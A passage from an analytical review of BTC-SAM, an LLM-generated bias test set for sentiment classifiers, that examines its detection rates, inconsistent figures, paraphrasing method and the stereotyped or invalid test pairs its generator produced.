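The other problem is that a test case with more versions has more chances to fail. An unbiased classifier that picked the wrong one of two labels for a random 3% of sentences would fail 5.8% of test cases with two versions and 14.1% of those with five. Real classifiers don't make mistakes at random, least of all on nearly identical sentences, so the effect is probably smaller in practice, but it still makes the rates hard to compare. BTC-SAM has about four versions per test case, while the Equity Evaluation Corpus and *CrowS-Pairs* have two and BiasTestGPT has barely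 more than two.

### Results on 14 classifiers

Kardkovács and colleagues picked 14 popular sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran all four test sets on them. These are the detection rates in their summary, converted to percentages:

| Bias type | Groups in BTC-SAM | Examples in prompts | BTC-SAM | CrowS-Pairs | BiasTestGPT | Equity Evaluation Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
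| Gender | 2 | Yes | 5.8% | 13.4% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Religion | 4 | Yes | 17% | 12.2% | – | – |
| Nationality | 5 | Yes | 14.4% | 11.2% | – | – |
| Race | 5 | No | 11.2% | 12.9% | 5% | 7.2% |
| Age | 3 | No | 11% | 13.1% | 4% | – |
| Disability | 4 | No | 20.5% | 31.4% | – | – |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | No | 17.2% | 20% | – | – |

BTC-SAM has a higher rate than BiasTestGPT and the templates in every comparison in the summary. Its rate is higher than that of *CrowS-Pairs* for religion and nationality, but lower for the other five categories.

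Gender is the fairest comparison, because BTC-SAM has only two versions per gender test case, like the other sets. Its rate for gender is less than half that of *CrowS-Pairs* and only about one percentage point above those of the other two sets. For religion and nationality, where BTC-SAM has a higher rate than *CrowS-Pairs*, it has four or five versions to compare.

The high rates for *CrowS-Pairs* don't show that it is the best test, because Blodgett and colleagues found flaws in it. *CrowS-Pairs* and BiasTestGPT also contain sentences written to test language models, while BTC-SAM prompts for sentences that might influence a sentiment classifier.

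The choice of classifiers affects the results too. Three of the 14 specialise in financial text, and one uses a language model trained on Spanish social media posts. Three others sort text into emotions. In one of BTC-SAM's reworded test cases, a classifier chose "admiration" when a woman was proud of her savings and "pride" when a man was. This counts as a failure, although both labels are positive.

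The results for individual classifiers give only limited support to Kardkovács and colleagues' claim that the four test sets largely agree on which classifiers are more prone to bias. On religion, a classifier for financial tweets failed 37.1% of the *CrowS-Pairs* cases but only 6.3% of BTC-SAM's, while a general Twitter classifier failed 7.6% of the *CrowS-Pairs* cases and 26.4% of BTC-SAM's. Ranking all 14 classifiers by their failure rates on the two sets gives a correlation of about 0.4, so a company looking for the fairest classifier could choose differently depending on the test set.

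The researchers also ran the tests on three small language models, where BTC-SAM's advantage over BiasTestGPT partly disappeared. BiasTestGPT's sentences about race produced failure rates of about 26% on two of the models, while BTC-SAM's rate on the same two was 3% or less. The paper labels these BTC-SAM results as gender, but they may be about race.

### Where the two sets of figures disagree

BTC-SAM's summary rate for each bias type should equal the average of its results for the 14 classifiers, which the paper lists separately. It does for five of the seven bias types. But for gender, the listed results average 11.2%, while the summary gives 5.8%.

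The summary gives 11.2% for race, but the detailed results have no entry for BTC-SAM on race. Someone may have put the race results under gender and left out the gender results. If so, the 5.8% could still be correct, but readers can't check it.

The other test sets have mismatches as well:

| Test set and bias type | Summary | Average of the 14 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Equity Evaluation Corpus, gender | 4.7% | 9.2% |
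| Equity Evaluation Corpus, race | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| BiasTestGPT, gender | 5% | 6.7% |
| BiasTestGPT, race | 5% | 7.6% |
| BiasTestGPT, age | 4% | 7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 12.2% | 15.4% |
| CrowS-Pairs, sexual orientation | 20% | 17.6% |

The differences remain when the three language models are included in the averages, and they matter most for the templates. If the detailed results are right and the entry for race is misplaced, the templates had higher detection rates than BTC-SAM for both gender (9.2% against 5.8%) and race (12.2% against 11.2%). Kardkovács and colleagues conclude that their system outperforms template-based methods. Its sentences may be more varied, but the detection rates are inconclusive.

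The comparison with *CrowS-Pairs* is more robust, because its direction is the same whichever set of figures is right. BTC-SAM is higher for religion and nationality and lower for age, disability, race and sexual orientation. It is also lower for gender, even if the 11.2% belongs there.

### Bias types without examples

BTC-SAM does not seem to need an example for each bias type. Its detection rates average 15% for the four types without examples and 12.4% for the three with them. The researchers take such results as evidence that the system generalises.

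The rates are consistent with that, but they measure it only indirectly. Gender, which has the fewest groups, pulls down the average for the types with examples. Invalid cases could also raise the rate for an unfamiliar bias type, which would make worse tests look better. Comparing the share of discarded cases for each type would be more informative, but the paper gives only overall figures.

These types are also new only in the sense that the prompt has no examples of them. ChatGPT's training data included plenty of text about age and disability, so it may have needed the examples mainly to learn the format. That would fit Reif and colleagues' finding that LaMDA followed new rewriting requests after seeing examples of other kinds of rewriting. A bias that people rarely write about would be a harder test, since the generator would have less to draw on.

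### What more examples, or better ones, might add

Kardkovács and colleagues did not test their prompts without examples or with a different number of examples, so we can't tell from their results how much the examples help. The closest evidence comes from research on explaining classifiers, which looks for small edits to a text that change the label a classifier gives it. In *FITCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) had language models make such edits and used the successful ones as examples in later prompts.

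The method first groups the texts by meaning and picks some from the centre of each group, so that the examples vary. A language model then edits each of these to change its label, guided by the words that most influenced a BERT classifier's prediction. The program keeps only the edits that the same classifier gives a new label. The prompt for each new text includes the remaining pairs of original and edited texts as examples, 10 for news articles and 8 for film reviews.

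The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time, using the model Qwen2.5-72B. The table shows the share of edits that changed the label, averaged over four ways of finding the important words.

| Version | News articles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 51% | 96% |
| Half as many examples | 15% | 92% |
| No check that the examples worked | 38% | 95% |
| No list of important words | 39% | 95% |

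The number of examples had the largest effect, but only for news articles. For film reviews, which are closer to BTC-SAM's task, half the examples were nearly enough.

More examples may not always help, though. Qwen succeeded on 15% of the news articles when given five examples, compared with 22% when given no examples but the list of important words. The five examples may have led it to make edits that were too small, since it changed less of the text with five than with ten.

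Wang and colleagues also chose Qwen2.5-72B for these trials because it performed worst on the task. The smaller Llama-3-8B, another of BTC-SAM's generators, changed the label of 93.5% of the news articles with a simple prompt and no examples, and between 94% and 96% with the full method. Examples may therefore matter much less for a generator that already does the task well.

The rates depend on how each language model classifies text as well as how it edits, because each model also checked whether its own edits had changed the label.

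A fairness tester could also check examples before using them, but the check would have to be different. An edit meant to explain a classifier succeeds when it changes the label, while a fairness test needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the group. People could check a few pairs for this, and the tester could put the ones that pass in the prompt. This would rule out examples like the fencer with no gun.

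Choosing the pairs that the model under test had failed would be a mistake because, as in ASTRAEA's second round, it would raise the failure rate without showing that the model is any more biased.

Telling the generator what was wrong with a particular attempt may work better than giving it fixed examples. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) gave models such as Llama-3.3-70B up to five rounds of feedback on each edit. On news articles, a prompt with fixed examples changed the label 53% of the time, and written feedback from the model itself raised this to 90%. However, the edited texts were less similar to the originals, with a similarity score of 0.53 compared with 0.69, and in a fairness test this loss would outweigh the gain.

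### BTC-SAM's generators and newer ones

BTC-SAM's sentences came from GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, which were already old when the paper appeared in November 2025. The researchers chose them partly because these models rarely refused prompts about stereotypes. They argue that it doesn't matter which model writes a test case as long as the case is valid. But they report detection rates only for the sentences from GPT-3.5, so they don't show whether the 2,808 test cases from Llama would give similar results.

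No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with a current generator. Newer models would probably make fewer simple mistakes, such as misreading "straight", but it is unclear how many invalid cases they would prevent.

The most similar recent work tests AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, rather than classifiers. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write short scenarios that end in a choice between two reasonable actions, such as giving medicine to a child with a fever or calling a nurse. The researchers give each scenario to agents playing people of different races, genders or political views, then compare the agents' choices.

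The scenario is the same for every group, so GPT-5.4 didn't have to write matching versions of it. The scenario must not hint at the trait being tested, so the researchers excluded one about race that offered a choice between "exploring international foods" and "browsing local products", because it could link race with foreignness.

Two researchers screened the scenarios that had produced significant differences. They removed 26 for hinting at the trait and 3 for not making sense, and kept 506. They discarded a much smaller share than BTC-SAM did, but GPT-5.4's task was also easier. Because the program could replace a scenario up to three times if it produced no clear difference between groups, Alexander and colleagues warn that their collection shows where bias can occur but doesn't measure how often it does.

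GPT-5.4 also had less say over its subjects than BTC-SAM's generators. The researchers took 268 everyday activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and combined each with race, gender and political views. Several other recent systems also limit the generator's choice of subject:

- *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* draws its stereotypes from *CrowS-Pairs*. GPT-4o mini reduced each of the 1,508 pairs to a topic and two groups, and the researchers corrected the results by hand.
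- In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives a template for a setting such as hiring, along with the groups. It has to write about two candidates with identical qualifications.
- In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna only turns existing prompts into shorter, more general ones, so that its own preferences don't determine the topics.
- *BiasLab* (2026) has the user name a topic as well as two groups. A model writes the test statements, and the user can edit them and must approve each one before it enters the test.

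## What paraphrasing adds to a fairness test

BTC-SAM's generator wrote 928 of its 5,898 test cases directly from an identity term and a concept term. Another 4,448 are rewordings of those. Rewording helps because a classifier may treat two groups alike in one sentence and differently in another with almost the same meaning. A tester who tries only one wording could miss a bias or overestimate it.

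### How much rewording a template changes the result

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) showed this in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* by rewording 14 templates from earlier fairness tests by hand. They made changes such as altering the verb tense, switching between active and passive voice, replacing words with synonyms or adding an exclamation mark. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation." A few specialists reviewed the new versions, and the researchers kept the 90 that a majority approved.

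They ran the old and new templates on versions of the language model RoBERTa for four tasks:

- **Sentiment.** The seven emotion templates by Kiritchenko and Mohammad show whether sentences about men or women get more positive scores.
- **Entailment.** The model reads a sentence such as "A nurse bought a car" and decides whether "A woman bought a car" follows. The right answer is always "neutral", because the first sentence doesn't mention the nurse's gender.
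- **Toxicity.** Five templates, such as "Being [identity] is [adjective]", show how unevenly false alarms and missed toxic sentences are spread across identity terms.
- **Word filling.** The template "[target] is [attribute]" shows what share of traits the model links more strongly with male words than with female ones.

| Task and measure | Rewordings | Original | Average after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
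| Entailment: share labeled neutral, women minus men | 3 | −0.114 | 0.028 |
| Entailment: average score for neutral, women minus men | 3 | −0.037 | 0.007 |
| Toxicity: unevenness of false alarms | 43 | 7.69 | 5.78 |
| Toxicity: unevenness of misses | 43 | 1.22 | 2.77 |
| Word filling: positive traits linked more with men | 4 | 21.7% | 52.5% |
| Word filling: negative traits linked more with men | 4 | 21.1% | 55.3% |

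Seshadri and colleagues summarise these changes as ranging from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase in measured bias. These percentages make some changes look worse than they are. The unevenness of misses rose by 127%, but from a low starting point. The unevenness of false alarms fell by only 25%, which was a larger change in absolute terms. The 162% increase was in the share of negative traits, which rose from 21% to 55%, closer to an even split.

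The results for individual wordings are more worrying than the averages. Putting the entailment template in the passive changed the gap from −0.114 to 0.175, reversing the direction of the bias. In the word-filling test, the model linked 71% of negative traits more strongly with men when the template said "was", but only 2.7% when it said "can be described as". Positive traits shifted in nearly the same way as negative ones, so the rewording mostly changed a general preference for male or female words, which the measure was supposed to correct for.

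The sentiment results were more robust to rewording. Men scored significantly higher on six of the seven original templates, and the seventh showed no significant difference. Thirteen of the 40 rewordings gave a different result from their original, but women scored significantly higher on only one of those. Most of the others gained or lost statistical significance, which can happen after a small change.

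Some of the rewordings also changed the meaning. For example, "[person] feels [emotion]" became a sentence about someone dealing with a situation, which need not match the person's mood. Seshadri and colleagues required only that the sentences be similar for the purposes of the task, not exactly equivalent.

Newer language models are still sensitive to wording. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), a small edit to the prompt cut Flan-T5-xxl's bias score on one gender test from 0.80 to 0.19. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five equivalent phrasings of the question. The share of stereotypes a model agreed with varied by 5 to 14 percentage points between phrasings, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

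Rewording can also show whether a developer has trained a model to pass a published test, because such a model might look fair only when given the test's exact wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested two models this way and found no sign of such training. However, reversing the rating scale in one test raised GPT-6 Luna's refusals from 10% to 61%, so changing the prompt can also affect how many answers the tester gets.

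### BTC-SAM's three rewording prompts

Seshadri and colleagues reworded templates by hand, while BTC-SAM uses a language model to reword whole sentences. BTC-SAM uses a separate prompt for each kind of variation, then writes versions of each new sentence for the other groups.

In the lexical prompt, Kardkovács and colleagues ask the generator for four new versions of a sentence, two that use synonyms and two that reverse the sentiment with antonyms or a negation. The generator must keep the social group the same and change as many other words as it can. They included the two reversals because 78% to 93% of the original sentences were positive, so negative text would have gone largely untested without the reversals.

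The syntactic prompt is an instruction to rephrase and extend each sentence "by adding context without altering the original meaning". The generator may reorder the parts of the sentence and use different grammatical structures.

The semantic prompt contains a list of sentences about a group and an instruction to write 20 new ones that follow the same pattern, including any stereotype behind it, but cover other topics. The results are new test sentences rather than paraphrases.

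One original sentence reads "The Asian engineer won the prestigious award for his groundbreaking research in robotics."

| Prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Lexical | "The Eastern technician secured the esteemed prize for his innovative study in automation." |
| Syntactic | The award comes first in the sentence, and a new clause praises the engineer's "exceptional skills in the field". |
| Semantic | An "ambitious Asian entrepreneur" launches a technology company. |

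The lexical version violates its instructions by changing "Asian" to "Eastern", which a classifier may not connect with ethnicity. It also turns an engineer into a technician, usually a less prestigious job. Asking for as many changed words as possible probably encourages such mistakes, because not every word has a close synonym.

### Measuring the variety

Kardkovács and colleagues measured lexical variety by counting unique tokens (roughly, different words). They measured syntactic variety using an edit distance between syntax trees, which show how the words in a sentence combine into phrases and clauses. The distance is the smallest number of parts a program must add, remove or relabel to turn one tree into the other.

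| Kind of sentence | Test cases | Different words | Average tree distance from original | Average words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 928 | 2,761 | – | 20.4 |
| Lexical rewording | 3,575 | 4,951 | 2.50 | 21.2 |
| Syntactic rewording | 873 | 3,142 | 4.80 | 28.2 |
| Semantic addition | 522 | 1,950 | – | 21.0 |

The lexical rewordings have by far the largest vocabulary, but there are nearly four times as many of them as originals. The syntactic rewordings allow a fairer comparison because there are about as many of them as originals. They contain 14% more distinct words than the originals, but they are also 38% longer.

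Length also affects the tree distance, because an added clause adds branches. The syntactic prompt includes an instruction to add context, so some of the 4.80 must come from extra material, not from rearranging the original sentence.

A third measure, the number of unique syntax patterns, is meant to count the different sentence structures in a set. Kardkovács and colleagues report values of 20.41 for the originals and 28.19 for the syntactic rewordings, and take the higher value as evidence of new structures. These values are almost certainly average sentence lengths, which is why they appear in the last column of the table above. Weighted by the number of test cases, the four values average 22.08, exactly the number of words per sentence the paper gives for the whole set. They therefore show only that the syntactic prompt makes sentences longer.

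Structural differences are useful between two wordings of a test, but they can spoil a counterfactual pair. *HInter* (2025) describes a system that changes the group in a text and then checks that the syntax trees of the original and changed versions are similar. BTC-SAM could require a small structural distance within a pair and a larger one between a pair and its rewording.

### How many new failures the rewordings found

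On average, about 118 of the 928 original test cases revealed bias in each classifier. Paraphrasing raised that total by half, because 51 lexical rewordings and 8 syntactic ones revealed bias that the originals had missed. Kardkovács and colleagues conclude that all kinds of linguistic variety matter in bias testing.

But these failures came from 3,575 lexical and 873 syntactic rewordings. Only 1.4% of the lexical and 0.9% of the syntactic rewordings revealed a new failure, while 13% of the original cases failed. The comparison slightly favors the original cases, because a rewording counts only if its original passed. Still, a tester who can read only a limited number of sentences would probably find more failures by testing new situations than by rewording old ones.

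Kardkovács and colleagues count the failures that appeared after rewording but not the ones that disappeared. We would need both counts, because if 59 cases failed only after rewording and a similar number failed only before it, the rewordings would mainly show that the results are unstable.

### A sentence about coding

In one example, the original sentence, "She immersed herself in coding, creating intricate algorithms and solving complex problems with ease," passed when paired with a version beginning "He immersed himself". The syntactic rewording failed: "Immersed in coding, she effortlessly created intricate algorithms and tackled complex problems."

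The rewording keeps the meaning well. It moves the main verb, turns "with ease" into "effortlessly" and replaces "solving" with "tackled". It also mentions the person's gender once instead of twice, so the pair that failed has the weaker gender cue. If a tester had used only the original sentence, the classifier would have passed.

The example shows that the verdict can depend on wording, but not how much the gap changed. A shift of 0.02 could be enough, since a gap of 0.19 passes and a gap of 0.21 fails. Kardkovács and colleagues don't give the scores for this pair or say which version scored higher.

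Other examples change the meaning of the sentence instead of paraphrasing it. A sentence about someone "extremely competitive" passed, while one about someone who "wasn't competitive at all" failed. Both are reasonable test sentences, but the second tests a different idea, perhaps that men ought to be ambitious. In another example, an emotion classifier labeled three sentences about American, Israeli and Ukrainian diplomats taking part in negotiations "neutral". The rewording added praise by saying that the diplomats "worked tirelessly" for peace, and the classifier then labeled the American sentence "admiration", the Israeli one "approval" and the Ukrainian one "neutral".

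This matters for the 51 new failures from lexical rewording, because half of the lexical prompt's output is supposed to reverse the sentiment. If most of the failures came from reversed sentences, the lesson would be to include negative situations in the test, whereas failures from synonyms would show that wording itself matters. Kardkovács and colleagues don't report failures from reversed sentences and synonyms separately.

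*Say It Another Way* (2025) shows why it helps to keep different kinds of paraphrase separate. The language model MPT-7B's bias score fell by 0.02 when the researchers put the questions into African American English, and rose by 0.01 when they used synonyms. These changes are small, but they would partly cancel out if the paraphrases were mixed together. Dialect can also signal the speaker's race, so changing it may change the group as well as the wording.

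### More attempts find more chance failures

Extra wordings give a pair more chances to fail, just as extra groups do. Suppose an accidental detail of the wording makes 2% of pairs fail, even when the classifier has no general bias between the groups. With five wordings, such as an original and its four lexical versions, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

This assumes the five results are independent. Paraphrases probably fail together more often than independent results would, so the true figure is likely between 2% and 9.6%.

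A chance failure rate of under 2% would be enough to produce all 51 new lexical failures, and a lower rate would explain the 8 syntactic ones. Nobody has measured the actual rate for these classifiers. Some of the failures may well reveal real bias, but we can't tell that from their number alone.

Gan and colleagues measured something similar for language models. When they asked about each stereotype in five ways, 17.1% of the answers changed at least once. They then compared three different wordings with three identical requests on a smaller set of 320 questions. The answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and in 6.3% with identical ones. Wording therefore had an effect, but more than half of the changes could have happened even if the wording had stayed the same.

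### Telling a steady bias from an unstable score

Instead of looking for any wording that fails, a tester can average the results and keep track of their direction. For K wordings of the same pair, the mean signed gap is

mean gap = (1/K) × Σ [s(xₖ) − s(x′ₖ)]

where s is the classifier's score, and xₖ and x′ₖ are the two versions of wording k. The tester must always subtract the groups in the same order. Here are invented gaps for two classifiers, calculated as the score for the man minus the score for the woman:

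| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | +0.25 | +0.22 | +0.18 | +0.21 | +0.215 |
| Classifier B | +0.25 | −0.22 | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.0025 |

With τ at 0.2, both classifiers fail on the first wording and on at least one of the others. A favours the man every time by about the same amount, while B favours the man twice and the woman twice. A tester who stops at the first failure would miss this difference and call both biased.

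Four wordings are enough to detect A's bias but not to rule out a similar bias in B. A standard 95% confidence interval for A's mean runs from about 0.17 to 0.26. For B, it runs from about −0.31 to +0.31, so B could still have a bias as large as A's. To find out, the tester would need more wordings or an average over many different pairs.

B is also unfair to individuals. Someone whose sentence resembles the first wording gets a worse score because of gender, even if someone else benefits from the second wording. The developer still needs to know which problem the classifier has, because B may need more stable scores in general, while A's problem is specific to gender.

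Averaging can hide a bias if the wordings differ in sentiment. For example, a classifier might exaggerate women's emotions, scoring happy sentences about women 0.2 higher than those about men and unhappy ones 0.2 lower. For two synonym versions and two reversed versions of a happy sentence, the men's score minus the women's would be −0.2, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.2, which average to zero. With BTC-SAM's lexical rewordings, a tester should therefore calculate separate means for positive and negative sentences.

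The method also needs scores that can be ranked from worse to better. After a lexical rewording, an emotion classifier labeled the text about a teenage couple at a concert "joy" and the text about a middle-aged couple "admiration", and neither label is obviously better. The tester could track the score for one emotion instead.

Counting changed answers can miss much of a model's gender bias. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in biographies, Qwen3-32B's choice of profession changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than when they paraphrased the text. But switching to the female version cut the odds of "professor" by about 40% on average. The model usually gave its choice such a high probability that this consistent shift rarely changed the answer.

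Using many wordings also makes the average bias score more accurate. Gan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing prompts for 200 responses per model. Using one template for all 200 stereotypes gave a score that differed from the reference score, calculated over all 360 templates, by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Drawing 200 combinations of stereotype and template at random reduced the difference to 1.9 points. The templates also varied the task, the tone and the role they gave the model, so paraphrasing alone would probably help less.

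### Rewording while keeping the group the same

Neither Fryer and colleagues nor Kardkovács and colleagues measured the effect of rewording alone. In the coding example, measuring it would mean comparing the two sentences about "she" with each other, then the two about "he".

BTC-SAM's published test cases already contain most of what this check needs, because they include an original and a reworded version for each group. A tester would have to leave out the reversed sentences, whose scores should change, and the syntactic rewordings that add praise. The remaining synonym versions would also have to change as much text as the group swap does.

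Repeating the same request is not an adequate substitute for paraphrasing it. Yang and colleagues made four kinds of changes to patient descriptions, including swapping the gender, and tested two language models on three questions. In 14 of the 24 combinations of change, model and question, the change had more effect than repeating the original request. In 12 of those 14, it did not have significantly more effect than a paraphrase. Repetition would show no variation in a classifier that always gives the same sentence the same score.

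*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses a control that takes less work. For each test case, the researchers replaced random words 20 times and checked whether swapping the name changed more decisions than these replacements did. They also corrected for having run 330 statistical tests, which addresses the problem of repeated attempts. But replacing random words can turn a sentence into nonsense, which may affect a model's decisions more than a sensible paraphrase would.

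Similarly, Yang and colleagues warn that a generated paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which makes the control too strict and can hide a real bias. Comparing the number of changed decisions makes small biases even harder to detect. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of AI agents for medical decisions, shows that if changing the group shifts the chance of a decision by δ, the expected rate of changed decisions rises by only δ², so a shift of 10 percentage points adds only 1 point. A model may therefore be biased even if changing the group alters no more decisions than paraphrasing does, which is another reason to look at signed gaps.

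### Changing the people instead of the wording

GenFair, a system by Srinivasan and Abdel (2025), varies its test inputs with fixed rules rather than a generator. It starts with 15 templates and applies mutation rules that mainly change the traits of the people in them. It also uses two standard software-testing methods. Equivalence partitioning groups inputs that the software should treat alike and takes examples from each group, while boundary value analysis picks values at the edges of a range.

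Its main target is intersectional bias, which affects people with a particular combination of traits. For instance, a classifier might treat women and older people fairly on average but give older women worse scores. Rewording a sentence about a woman would not reveal this unless one of the new versions happened to mention age.

GenFair's fault detection rates were 0.73 and 0.69 on two language models, compared with 0.54 and 0.51 for ordinary templates and 0.39 and 0.36 for ASTRAEA. It scored only slightly higher than the templates for syntactic diversity (10.06 against 9.56), so the extra failures probably came from the choice of people rather than from sentence structure.

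Part of the increase could come from invalid pairs, though, because some of GenFair's rules change more than one trait or alter the sentence's meaning. Fixed rules are easier to inspect than a generator's rewordings, but a bad rule repeats the same mistake in every test case it produces.

Comparing a fairness test's results with bias measured in real text is a better way to judge the test than counting the failures it finds. Quiroga, Bravo-Marquez and Barriere (2025) made this comparison in *Adapting Bias Evaluation to Domain Contexts using Generative Models*. They had language models adapt two sets of templates to the style of Twitter posts and Wikipedia talk pages, and the adapted sentences gave bias estimates closer to those from real-world data than the original templates did. Their result suggests prompting the generator to match the text a classifier will read, whereas BTC-SAM's lexical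 prompt is to change as many words as possible.

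## Stereotypes and gaps that the generator brings into the tests

In BTC-SAM, the generator chooses the concept terms and situations as well as the wording. Kardkovács and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 brought stereotypes into the test cases. They still argue that it doesn't matter which language model writes a case as long as the case is valid, meaning it is relevant enough to draw a response from the classifier and has the right structure for a test.

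A single test pair can be sound even if its author is prejudiced. If two sentences differ only in the group they mention and a classifier scores them 0.3 apart, it has treated the groups differently, whoever wrote them.

Testers usually want to measure a classifier's failure rate, or to conclude from a low rate that the classifier is safe to use, and both depend on the whole set of test pairs. Inherited bias, meaning a stereotype, gap or slant that comes from the generator, can distort the rate by making some pairs invalid. Even when every pair is valid, it can distort the rate by affecting which situations the set includes and how positive the sentences are.

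### Details that change along with the group

Kardkovács and colleagues describe the generator's mistakes in useful detail. Many of them occurred when it rewrote a sentence for another group and changed other things to match:

- A Christian teacher at a Sunday school became a Muslim teacher at a "Friday school". The researchers know of no such institution.
- When the generator replaced Latino friends with white ones, it sent them to the "American club" to dance salsa, as if white people were the default Americans.
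- A young athlete trained for a basketball tournament if Christian, the Maccabiah Games if Jewish and a tournament in Kabaddi, a South Asian contact sport, if Muslim.
- Black friends shared a barbecue in the neighbourhood, Indian friends hot pots in Chinatown, Latino friends tacos in the Latino district, and white friends hot pots in the city centre.

The generator also confused Sikhs with Muslims and had them observe Ramadan or Eid.

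The pair that changed a pastor's soup at a church into an imam's biryani at a mosque has the same fault. The church version is also odd because it takes place during a Ramadan celebration.

Strict counterfactual fairness also changes whatever the trait would have brought about, so someone has to decide what follows from belonging to a group. Here that was left to the generator, which produced stereotyped details. Placing an imam's meal at a mosque could be defended under this definition, since an imam would be more likely to eat there, but being Muslim doesn't make anyone play Kabaddi.

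Kardkovács and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They call the basketball and Kabaddi sentence an error, but they credit BTC-SAM with uncovering new stereotypes when it gives a Christian a beanie, a Jew a kippah, a Sikh a turban and a Muslim a kufi. If the hats differ within a test case, the test could count a classifier's reaction to the word "beanie" as religious bias.

A modest share of invalid pairs can change the result a lot. Suppose 150 of 1,000 pairs are invalid and 30% of them fail, while only 5% of the other 850 fail. The test reports

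(150 × 0.30 + 850 × 0.05) / 1,000 = 8.75%

The reported rate is 75% higher than the true rate, and slightly more than half of the failures come from invalid pairs. The error can also reverse a comparison between classifiers. A second classifier that fails 6% of the valid pairs but only 10% of the invalid ones has a reported rate of 6.6%, so it looks fairer than the first although it is less fair.

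The share of invalid pairs in BTC-SAM's final set is unknown. Four of the 18 pairs in the paper change more than the group, but all 18 had failed on several classifiers, so they probably include a higher share of invalid pairs than the rest of the set. Kardkovács and colleagues marked the inaccuracies they found in the published data, so anyone could calculate the failure rates with and without the marked cases, but the paper doesn't.

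Invalid pairs can also hide bias. If a classifier lowers the score for mentions of Muslims but raises it for the words "mouth-watering biryani", the two effects may cancel out. Fryer and colleagues left poor rewrites out of their analysis of Perspective because such rewrites can make the change in score too large or too small.

Yang and colleagues call an edit like this a compound treatment, because it combines the intended change with others. Their usual control, a paraphrase that keeps the group, would not expose the problem here, since a paraphrase of the soup sentence is still about soup. A tester would have to vary the group and the dish separately. Here are invented scores for the four combinations:

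| | Soup | Biryani |
|---|---|---|
| Pastor at a church | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Imam at a mosque | 0.84 | 0.59 |

BTC-SAM's pair fails the test because the first and last scores differ by 0.26. But changing only the religion moves the score by just 0.01, so the classifier is reacting to the dish. That could still harm South Asian restaurants if a company used the classifier on food reviews, but the developer would have to fix how the classifier responds to the dish rather than to religion.

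### Situations that are missing from the tests

Now suppose that every pair is valid, but the generator rarely writes about the situations in which the classifier is biased.

| | Share of real use | Share of tests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations where the classifier is biased | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| All other situations | 80% | 95% | 2% |
| Overall failure rate | 5.6% | 2.9% | |

In real use, the classifier would fail on 0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 2% = 5.6% of such pairs. Its failure rate in the test is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%, about half as much. Checking the pairs for mistakes would not reveal the problem, because each pair is correct on its own.

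Kardkovács and colleagues agree that coverage matters, but they measure it mainly by how varied the vocabulary is. A generator can use many different words and still repeat the same few situations.

### Two test sets from the same survey

Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, came close to testing BTC-SAM's argument directly. They started with stereotypes that people had described about their own group in two surveys, an earlier one of LGBTQ+ people and a new one of 203 Jewish respondents.

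Human annotators had reduced the answers to short phrases such as "are greedy". A program put each phrase into templates to make pairs such as "All Jews are greedy" and "All Christians are greedy". Felkner and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 extract phrases from the same answers and used them to build a second version of each test set, with the same templates, names and comparison groups.

The researchers measured bias with the same kind of stereotype score as BiasTestGPT. If the choice of author didn't matter, models that scored high on one version should have scored high on the other. They checked this with R², the share of the variation in one set of scores explained by a straight-line fit to the other. R² was 0.73 for the Jewish sets, only 0.14 for the LGBTQ+ sets, and 0 for the sentences about lesbians.

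The pairs in both versions follow the same templates and change only the group, but the two versions contain different stereotypes. More than 30% of GPT-3.5's phrases for the LGBTQ+ survey, and nearly 20% for the Jewish one, expressed something that was not in the respondent's answer. The model often used a few stock phrases, such as "are promiscuous" and "are confused", or "are greedy" and "are manipulative". These are real stereotypes, but they replaced more specific ones that the respondents had reported.

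GPT-3.5 also reversed the meaning of some answers, including 29% of the phrases about lesbians. Many lesbians had reported being catcalled and treated as sex objects, but the resulting test sentences included "Lesbians catcall others". Judging by the percentages, this group had only about 17 phrases, so a few bad ones could have distorted its scores.

Some of the disagreement comes from incomplete phrases, such as "Jews control", rather than from the choice of stereotypes. These phrases would make poor test sentences whatever their subject. A newer model would probably extract the phrases more accurately. But GPT-3.5 had an easier task here than in BTC-SAM, where it had to generate the stereotypes without survey answers.

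### How language models describe people

Studies of how language models portray groups can indicate which situations a generated test set is likely to leave out. For *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 2,700 descriptions and compared those of black and white people with descriptions that crowdworkers had written.

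The generated descriptions used more words from a list of stereotypes than the human ones did, but only words that sounded positive or neutral, such as "tall" and "athletic". The models never used words such as "poor", "uneducated" and "criminal", which were also on the list of stereotypes about black people. A test set with the same slant would include black athletes but nobody described as black and poor, so it could not show whether a classifier is fair to black people who are poor.

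The prompt affects which stereotypes appear, though. When BTC-SAM prompted another version of GPT-3.5 for stereotypes, its terms for black people included "disadvantaged" and "single parent household" as well as "athlete".

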